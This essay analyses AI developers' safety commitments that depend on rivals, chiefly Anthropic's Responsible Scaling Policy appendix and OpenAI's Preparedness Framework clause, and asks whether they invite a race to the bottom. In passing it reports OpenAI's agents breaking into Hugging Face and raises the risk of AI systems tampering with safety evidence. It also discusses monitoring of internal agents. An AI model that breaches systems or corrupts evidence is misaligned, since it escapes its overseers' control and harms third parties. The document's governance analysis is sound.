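# AI developers' safety commitments that depend on their competitors, and whether verification can prevent a race to the bottom

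## What is a competitor-contingent safety commitment, and why would a company make one?

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "competitor-contingent commitments" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for pledges whose content depends on what rival developers do or are able to do. One such pledge covers the most powerful AI systems Anthropic expects to build. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably powerful system, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or improve on those rivals' precautions, as far as it can judge them, and will delay its own work until it does. If even one such rival cannot make that case, this particular pledge does not apply.

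Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, a delayed release, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By March 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that had proposed the idea. The dangers these frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

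### Capability triggers and rival triggers

Safety frameworks already contain many conditions, and the different kinds are easy to confuse. The usual kind concerns the developer's own model: if the model can do X, the developer applies safeguard Y. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed set capability thresholds of this kind. Anthropic built its original policy on them (Anthropic, 2026). If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It activated such protections in May 2025.

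A competitor-contingent commitment differs from other conditional pledges in its trigger, the condition that someone must show has been met before the pledge applies. The trigger is what other companies do, so the pledge takes the form "if our rivals do X, we do Y."

The difference matters mostly because a developer has far more access to its own model than to a rival's. Even with full access, testing may not settle how dangerous a model is. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. To apply a rival trigger, a company may need to answer an equally difficult question without full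 access to the model, and also judge safeguards it mostly cannot see, at an organisation with every reason to look good.

Competitors can also affect whether a commitment that depends on their behavior still applies. A competitor that drops its own safeguards may release other companies from an obligation. Competitors have no such influence over a commitment that depends on a model's capabilities, such as whether Claude knows how to culture a pathogen.

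A single pledge can depend on both a model's capabilities and what rivals do. Anthropic's most demanding rival-triggered promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which in its policy means models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and development.

### The collective action problem

Developers justify making their own safety depend on their competitors' by citing a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all acted but no single party gains by acting alone. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, while each developer bears the burden of its own caution.

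OpenAI's safety measures illustrate those costs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. In September OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said in a November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it did so "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

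Suppose five companies contribute equally to some danger. A company that makes such a sacrifice to eliminate its own share bears the full loss but removes only a fifth of the danger. In practice it may remove less, because its customers can move to the other four. Some dangers also don't add up across companies, since a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it.

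Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 for reasons of this kind. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its separate argument that a single company may be unable to achieve some safeguards at any price seems stronger. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research institute RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

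The argument against pausing alone rests on a prediction that less careful rivals would take the lead, and Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The prediction holds only if the company that pauses is near the front (otherwise its pause would not give a rival the lead), its rivals really are less careful, and they do not slow down in response. The argument also serves the interests of a company that would rather not pause.

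Worse, every developer can make the same argument. Each can believe that it is one of the responsible ones, and can usually point to a less responsible one. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, and their assumption that the others will go ahead regardless comes true because they all acted on it. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, raised a similar worry in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice.

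Much depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On that reading, the old promise also depended on competitors, but less visibly. Stating the condition openly would then sacrifice little protection and give outsiders something they can hold the company to. But if Anthropic would have kept the stricter promise, the public has lost some protection.

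Part of the dispute is about which risk to count. Marginal risk is the risk that a developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. Anthropic defines an argument from marginal risk as the argument that its own systems' risks look relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the five companies described earlier each released a model that gave the same help with a weapon, each could truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing to the risk from the other four. Yet together they would have created the whole danger, and they could have avoided it together even though no one company could prevent the others' releases. Anthropic does commit to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small, so the total risk is at least considered.

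### Promising to act if the others do

One response is for each company to promise the costly measure on condition that the rest adopt it too. Zach Stein-Perlman proposed this in *AI companies' commitments*, published on 29 May 2024 in *AI Lab Watch*, his newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, and also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The proposal covers measures that would be good if every frontier developer took them, but costly and ineffective if only one did. Stein-Perlman recommended that a company commit to such a measure if it gets assurance that all the other frontier developers will take it too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance. He separately discussed commitments "conditional on dangers", which respond to warning signs and are meant for cases where people disagree about how large the risks are.

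Such a promise appeals to a company because it would not have to bear the burden of caution alone. The promise also gives its rivals a new reason to be careful, since the company will be careful if they are. A rival that would not slow down alone might do so if the company slowed down too.

The request for an explanation of how to get assurance may be the more important half of the proposal. If two companies each promise "I will if you will", both keep their word whether both act or neither does. Something has to prompt them to act, and a company that never says what evidence would satisfy it can wait forever without breaking its promise. Requiring *all* other developers to join makes this harder still, because one holdout releases everybody. In the same post, Stein-Perlman noted that no developer had yet made a concrete commitment on using external auditors, who would be one obvious source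 of assurance.

### Four forms of pledge

"I will if you will" is only one shape that a competitor-contingent commitment can take. Developers have made pledges of four forms:

- Match upward: when rivals' safeguards turn out to be better, the company raises its own (an upward clause), as Anthropic promises.
- Relax downward: when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the company may lower its own requirements (a downward clause), a right that OpenAI reserved in April 2025.
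- Delay while in the lead: as long as no rival is close behind, the company holds its model back until it can make a strong case for safety, as Anthropic also promises.
- Stop competing and assist: when a careful rival is about to reach the goal first, the company gives up the race and helps, as OpenAI promised in 2018.

The last pledge is the most drastic. The goal was artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, and OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The pledge is missing from the new principles that OpenAI published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. The downward clause, which comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, may also change, since by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains it.

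Each of these commitments requires a company to know different things about its rivals. A company that strengthens or relaxes its safeguards to match its rivals' must judge how strong theirs are. One that delays while in the lead must know how far along its rivals are. One that stands aside for a rival must judge both that rival's progress and its values.

Upward and downward clauses also work differently when a company lacks evidence about its competitors. Under its upward clause, Anthropic promises to match careful rivals only if there is strong evidence that they are careful, so without that evidence the promise does not apply and Anthropic may do less. OpenAI's downward clause requires the company to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed before it relaxes anything, so without that evidence OpenAI should carry on as before. Whether it does depends on how honestly it applies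 its own standard of proof.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

These pledges are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because it expects the others to, and all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. This can happen even if no competitor is reckless. Anthropic writes of an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, an apt word because a mistaken belief about a rival can start one just as a true belief can.

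A race to the top is the reverse process, in which one developer's better practice leads others to adopt it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this idea central to his account of why the company exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that it means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting the market spread it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He gives the example of recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees something similar at times with customers and the media. Amodei is an interested party and is recalling events without giving numbers, but the mechanism is plausible.

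Amodei also admits that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. If even the best practice is inadequate, as he thinks it is, the improvement does not justify the faster race. The same objection applies to upward clauses, because a promise to match the best rival's practice does not ensure that this practice is good enough.

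An upward clause adds to the market forces Amodei describes because it obliges a company to match a rival's safety improvement, which would otherwise only embarrass it. For that to work, the improvement has to be legible, meaning it is presented so that outsiders, including rivals, can judge whether the safety claim is true. A safe company may not be legible. For example, it may protect its model weights very well but have good reason to say little about how, since the details would help a thief. Rivals may then assume its protection is poor and cut their own precautions, even though no one had cut any before.

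OpenAI wrote in its November statement that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. As a step towards a shared measure of progress, it decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The figures would help a rival judge how far along OpenAI is and whether the rival holds a lead, but they contain no information about OpenAI's safeguards.

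## What has Anthropic promised to do if its rivals are safe, or far behind?

Anthropic's promises about its rivals are all in one table, Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. If Anthropic is well ahead of its rivals, or if all its close rivals are demonstrably safe, it will delay its own work until it meets a certain standard. If a rival has only adopted a better protection, Anthropic will try to catch up but need not delay anything. The table does not cover a close rival that is unsafe, or one whose safety Anthropic cannot judge, and much of the argument about the policy is about these two cases.

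### What each clause requires

The lead clause applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model (one past its threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then promises to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to make that argument, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

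Anthropic needs clear evidence to conclude that nobody is close behind, but it is released from its duty if it simply stops believing this. It also leaves "soon" and "significant lead" undefined. Leads in this industry are short. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in autumn 2026, Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If "soon" means within a few months, the lead clause will seldom apply. If it means a shorter period, a serious delay could use up the whole lead, and the duty would end before the safety argument was finished.

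For models at this level, Anthropic recommends that a developer show in its safety argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The same should hold for malicious insiders with the fullest access, and the controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model has not picked up dangerous goals in training, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument by then, so Anthropic wants the analysis to allow for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence.

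The security part of this standard also depends on rivals, although Appendix A does not mention it. Anthropic expects it to mean roughly SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. But the exact requirement would depend on the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to secure their model weights against one another, so a regime that rivals could trust would make the standard easier to meet.

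The matching clause applies if there is strong evidence that *every* close competitor is careful. Anthropic must then meet or exceed those competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can establish this with its best efforts, even if that means delaying its own work.

Companies are compared on their overall safety posture, so Anthropic could have a weaker safeguard than a rival in one area if it had a stronger one in another. For example, a rival might guard its model weights better but monitor its internal AI agents less closely. Under the policy, Anthropic decides which company is safer, and it has given no method for making the comparison.

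Anthropic calls the remaining row "general upleveling". This clause is the mildest of the three and the broadest, since it isn't restricted to highly capable models and a single rival can trigger it. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a protection that reduces Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent. Anthropic must also be able to introduce the protection with no more effort or cost than the competitor. If both conditions are met, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match or beat that standard, but won't necessarily delay any model.

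The cost condition could exclude many cases. A rival that owns its data centres might install hardware protections for model weights cheaply, while a company that rents much of its computing power might find the same protections expensive or impossible. The clause would then not apply, even though the rival's weights were safer. Anthropic also does not explain whether the "clear" evidence required by the lead clause is a higher or lower standard than the "strong" evidence required by the other two.

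### When is a model "highly capable"?

Neither duty to delay can take effect until Anthropic itself has a highly capable model or is close to having one. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. To cross it, either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or AI progress must undergo a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating the research.

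Dramatic acceleration means that the rate of progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to double. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective, for a combined gain of 9 times. Progress has doubled when a single year brings the gain of two ordinary years, or about 81 times (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

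Anthropic has changed this test twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared the current rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were contributing little to the research. Version 3.4 keeps that comparison but also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace that developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It also requires that the trend look "likely" to bring still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

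Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress run out, so that overall progress continues at the same rate. The April comparison would count that as a doubling, but the July test does not. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might just continue as before, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. That aim is sensible, but the same threshold triggers the duties in Appendix A, so the change also postponed the point at which Anthropic might have to delay because its rivals are safe or far behind.

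Anthropic does not appear to have declared the threshold crossed or announced that any row of Appendix A applies. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

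METR has since questioned this. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had tightened the test one week before 15 July.

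On the same day, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looks already crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

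The threshold is a factor of 2, which is inside METR's interval but slightly above its central estimate of 1.9, so the numbers alone are inconclusive. AI may already have been speeding up research before October 2025, in which case the increase over an unaided rate would be larger than 1.9. But Anthropic's test uses the *fastest* sustained unaided pace, which could be higher than METR's baseline and make the increase smaller. A benchmark index is also only a rough measure of overall capability. Still, Cotra's reading seems at least as natural as the opposite one, particularly since the test allows for a doubling that Anthropic merely expects.

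Outsiders will have trouble investigating this further. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic therefore decides whether its own duties have begun, and it has good commercial reasons, and perhaps good safety reasons, to keep some of the evidence from the rivals those duties concern.

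### One opaque rival is enough

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, whether it must delay depends on what it knows about competitors that have one or soon will.

| What Anthropic knows | Clause that applies | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no rival is near | Lead | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every near rival can contain catastrophic risk | Matching | Yes, until it matches those rivals' overall precautions |
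| One near rival is demonstrably unsafe | Neither | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell whether one near rival is safe | Neither | No |

The upleveling clause could apply alongside any of these, but it never makes delay compulsory.

Anthropic clearly intended the result for an unsafe rival, which follows from its argument against pausing alone. That argument makes the result harder to defend for an opaque rival, which may be perfectly careful. If four near competitors could each prove that their safeguards were excellent, and a fifth had equally good safeguards but published nothing about them, Anthropic would have no duty to match any of them, even though every company in the race except possibly Anthropic would be safe.

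Because the matching clause requires strong evidence about all near rivals, it becomes less likely to apply as their number grows, even if every one of them is safe. If Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each safe rival, independently of the others, the clause has an 80 per cent chance of applying with one near rival and about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) with four. The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the chance would also fall with any other figure between 0 and 100 per cent.

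Secrecy about progress causes a similar problem for the lead clause. METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026. If a rival has similar unreleased models, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that the rival is far behind, and the lead clause does not apply without such evidence. Appendix A also does not specify whether a company counts as near under the matching clause when Anthropic cannot tell. If it does count, Anthropic needs strong evidence about that company's safeguards; otherwise, Anthropic can leave the company out and may have to match the rest.

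Anthropic concedes that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited." It expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to establish which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes the commitments will help to the extent that other developers put safety first and invest in demonstrating it clearly.

Anthropic also says that Appendix A does not stop it from being more cautious than the clauses require, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases they do not cover. Its delay in autumn 2026 was voluntary in this way. But rivals and the public can rely much less on a company's statement that it may pause than on a commitment that it must, especially when pausing would be expensive.

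Anthropic's policy also contains plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It plans to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it activated in 2025. For automated AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and irregularities in training. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish the noteworthy findings. These plans would reduce the risk, but Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee, on its own, how safe AI this advanced will be.

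### The procedure for arguing from marginal risk

Anthropic might want to go ahead with a model even though it believes that AI of this kind is dangerous. Appendix A would not prevent this if a close rival were unsafe or opaque. Anthropic would naturally defend its decision by arguing from marginal risk, and it has set up a separate procedure for such arguments.

The procedure begins if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and if it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then cover four additional subjects in its Risk Report, the public assessment that it issues every three to six months:

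- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards, present and future, compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it did to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage regulation.

Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

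The company must write down that the entire industry, itself included, is dangerous before it can use that danger as an excuse. This is a real constraint, because the admission would be uncomfortable to publish. The trustees' approval is also worth something, since they would not profit from the release. However, the report must include any argument that rests "partly" on marginal risk, while the trustees need to approve only those in which it plays a major role, and the policy does not specify who decides how large the role was.

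A more serious weakness is that Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has *strong* evidence that they are safe, but it can cite the risks they pose after reporting what it knows about them, however little that is. If Anthropic knows little about a rival, it therefore might not have to match that rival but could still cite it when arguing that the danger exists regardless of what Anthropic does. OpenAI's downward clause is stricter on this point, at least on paper, because it requires rigorous confirmation.

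The Board and the Trust could insist on better evidence, but they would mostly rely on Anthropic's account of its competitors. Anthropic may redact confidential business information from the public version of its report. It guarantees an outside review of the fuller version only when the report is significantly redacted and covers highly capable models, although the Trust can ask for a review at other times.

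Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post otherwise critical of the report's reasoning. Anthropic judged the absolute risk from automated AI research to be low, and METR agreed, so Anthropic did not need to excuse a high risk in that area by pointing to its rivals.

### How the clauses on rivals changed

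Anthropic's original pledge had almost the opposite structure. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), like earlier versions, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

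In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It might do so because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This clause was in force when OpenAI published a similar one in April 2025.

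Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, dated 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge and introduced the appendix on competitors. The marginal-risk procedure kept the main elements of the old footnote: the argument that Anthropic adds little risk, the admission that the total risk is high, and the efforts to get governments to act. The footnote's emergency exception became one of the ordinary ways to justify a decision. In exchange, Anthropic promised for the first time to match rivals that are demonstrably careful and to adopt their better protections.

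The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic does not know how safe a rival is. Under version 2.1, Anthropic's duty to pause applied unless another developer was creating a serious danger. A rival whose safety nobody could judge did not clearly meet that description, so the duty still applied. Under the current policy, Anthropic is free to continue in the same situation.

Version 3.1 followed on 2 April, after readers had pointed out two unclear passages. One change was to the research threshold. The other made explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic said this had always been true, which is right, since a company can pause without its policy saying so. The new sentence corrects the impression that Anthropic would pause only in the listed situations, but it does not restore any part of the duty that the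 February rewrite removed.

Three more versions came out by July. Their listed changes don't alter the wording of the three scenarios, though the July revision of the research threshold affects when two of them can apply. More changes are probably coming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced plans, in a roadmap dated 19 October, for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. Amodei wrote in November that the company hopes to formalize over time the voluntary steps it has taken.

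### Was it right to replace the unconditional pledge?

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports how Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time*. He said that with AI advancing so quickly, he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its requirements when a competitor was moving ahead without safeguards. Kaplan's reason therefore better explains why Anthropic wanted an exception for reckless rivals than why it dropped the duty in cases where nobody has shown that a rival is reckless.

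The footnote did not, however, excuse Anthropic from a safeguard that no single company can achieve. If every competitor was reasonably careful but no company could achieve the required security, Anthropic would have had to stop while the others, which had made no such promise, continued. That is a stronger reason for the rewrite, though Anthropic could instead have changed the unachievable requirements and kept the general duty to pause.

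Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, puts less weight on whether a promise is unbreakable. He hoped, among other things, that companies' voluntary practices under such policies would influence regulation. Governments could treat those practices as a minimum and build on them if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong, and if it was weak, the practices might be the best that anyone could get. A protection that many companies use can affect policy even if none of them has irrevocably promised to keep it.

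There is some evidence for the mechanism. GovAI credits frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators can also draw on the new policy, which sets out what every developer should do at each level of capability and proposes that third parties judge whether they have done it. But Karnofsky's argument is about practices, and a duty to stop before an unacceptable risk is not yet a practice in his sense, because it is meant for a situation that has not come up. If no developer promises to stop, lawmakers who want to require it cannot point to an industry standard that already does.

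Karnofsky also says that the old commitments depended on rivals, and the text of version 2.1 supports this. Critics who describe the change as a switch from an absolute promise to a conditional one are therefore overstating it. But his point leaves out the reversal of the default, which seems to be the larger change in a race, since most of what developers know about each other's safeguards is uncertain.

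In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. He then judges the new policy in its own right and identifies flexibility as its basic design principle. That description fits Appendix A, which leaves "soon" undefined and includes promises of best efforts, and the safety roadmap, whose aims Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments. It fits the procedures less well, because Anthropic has committed itself to a timetable for Risk Reports, to showing the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and to getting the Trust's approval of outside reviewers.

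The complaint about reliance applies especially to commitments that depend on competitors, because these are meant to influence rivals, who will respond only if they expect Anthropic to keep its promises. Anthropic has now shown that it will withdraw a central promise when it concludes that circumstances have changed. The Board can also amend Appendix A after consulting the Trust, and need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A competitor deciding whether to spend money on proving its safety, in the hope that Anthropic will then have to match it, would have to consider that Anthropic might change the commitment.

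In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to regulation, listed the new policy among the company's disappointing decisions, arguing that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with his own list, which included strictly filtering biology questions, delaying the Mythos model, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost.

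Calvin is nearly right about the text. The lead clause is still a unilateral commitment to slow down, but it applies only when Anthropic could do so without immediately losing its position. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices nobody has required of it, and so might pause even in cases Appendix A doesn't cover. They are weaker evidence that it would give up the lead to a dangerous rival, which would be a much larger sacrifice. Amodei regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

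GovAI's view that a company should be honest about its constraints partly supports the rewrite, since Anthropic is now open about what it will not promise. But Anthropic could have been just as honest while promising to delay unless it had good evidence that a close rival was unsafe. That promise would still have answered the argument about letting the least careful developer set the pace, and it would have kept the duty to delay in place when Anthropic simply could not tell whether a rival was safe.

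One objection to such a promise is that it would reward secrecy. A reckless competitor could disclose nothing about its safeguards, leave Anthropic without the evidence it needed to resume, and take the lead in the meantime. Under the present wording, secrecy harms the public instead, because a careful competitor that discloses nothing releases Anthropic from a duty it would otherwise have. Which error is worse depends on how many of the secretive companies are reckless and how much harm a wasted delay would do. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either.

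## How do other developers tie their safeguards to their rivals?

Anthropic's promises apply when its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a clause for when a rival is careless. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability makes unprecedented ways of causing severe harm possible, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

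The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but only in the same capability area, so a rival's weak safeguards against hacking would not let OpenAI weaken its protection against bioweapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement OpenAI published the same day, mentions only a rival that *releases* such a system. The full text also covers unreleased systems, which outsiders cannot test and may not know about.

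### What OpenAI would have to show

OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that a rival has done this. To do so, it must establish what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Once the model is public, OpenAI can test its capabilities directly, but the safeguards are harder to assess. OpenAI lists three ways a developer might stop malicious users: the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it, monitoring catches people who get past the refusals, or only trusted customers get access. An outsider can try to trick the model, but can learn little about the monitoring without access to the company.

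As Constantin reported, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rival that judged OpenAI's safeguards by its published policies that summer could easily have wrongly assumed that monitoring was in place.

The clearest case would be a rival that publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the rival cannot monitor its use, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI could confirm most of this without the rival's cooperation.

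OpenAI must also judge that lowering its requirements would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." To do that, it would have to estimate how many people could already get the same help from the rival. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and 90 of them could use the rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI removed its own protections, it might also help the remaining 10, who perhaps find the rival's model too expensive or too hard to run. Nobody has good numbers for real attackers. OpenAI also doesn't define "meaningfully", so even with perfect data it would have to decide whether 10 more potential attackers are too many.

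OpenAI can meet its duty to acknowledge the adjustment publicly without any evidence about rivals. The acknowledgment is still valuable because outsiders could challenge OpenAI's account of the rival, and the rival could correct it. However, the clause sets no deadline for the announcement and does not require OpenAI to publish the evidence that the rival was careless.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are. This condition is the most demanding because outsiders must be able to check a comparison of the two companies' safeguards. OpenAI's short announcement omits the duty to share information.

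Outsiders might not be able to tell how far OpenAI had lowered its requirements, because they don't know exactly what they were before. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice for safeguards against misuse. It also argues that nobody can judge how secure a company is from principles as general as those OpenAI lists. If so, OpenAI could relax its safeguards considerably and still claim to meet its ordinary standard, without using the clause.

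### Rivals also count in ordinary decisions

The framework also refers to rivals in a passage that has attracted less attention. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, assesses whether each new model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

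None of the four conditions applies to this assessment. The group could conclude that safeguards are sufficient partly because a rival's model already poses the same danger, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment because formally it would not have made one. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it may redact or summarise what it discloses about its results and safeguards. If no rival offers a dangerous capability, the group might also use the baseline to ask for stronger safeguards, since OpenAI's release would add more risk.

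In both cases OpenAI decides for itself. Its advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The clause on careless rivals does not require approval from anyone outside the company.

### Does the clause invite a race to the bottom?

Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from advanced AI, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He added that the companies were racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting how dangerous it was. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause signalled that a race to the bottom was coming and that nothing OpenAI said about safety was fixed, because competitive pressure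 governs its decisions.

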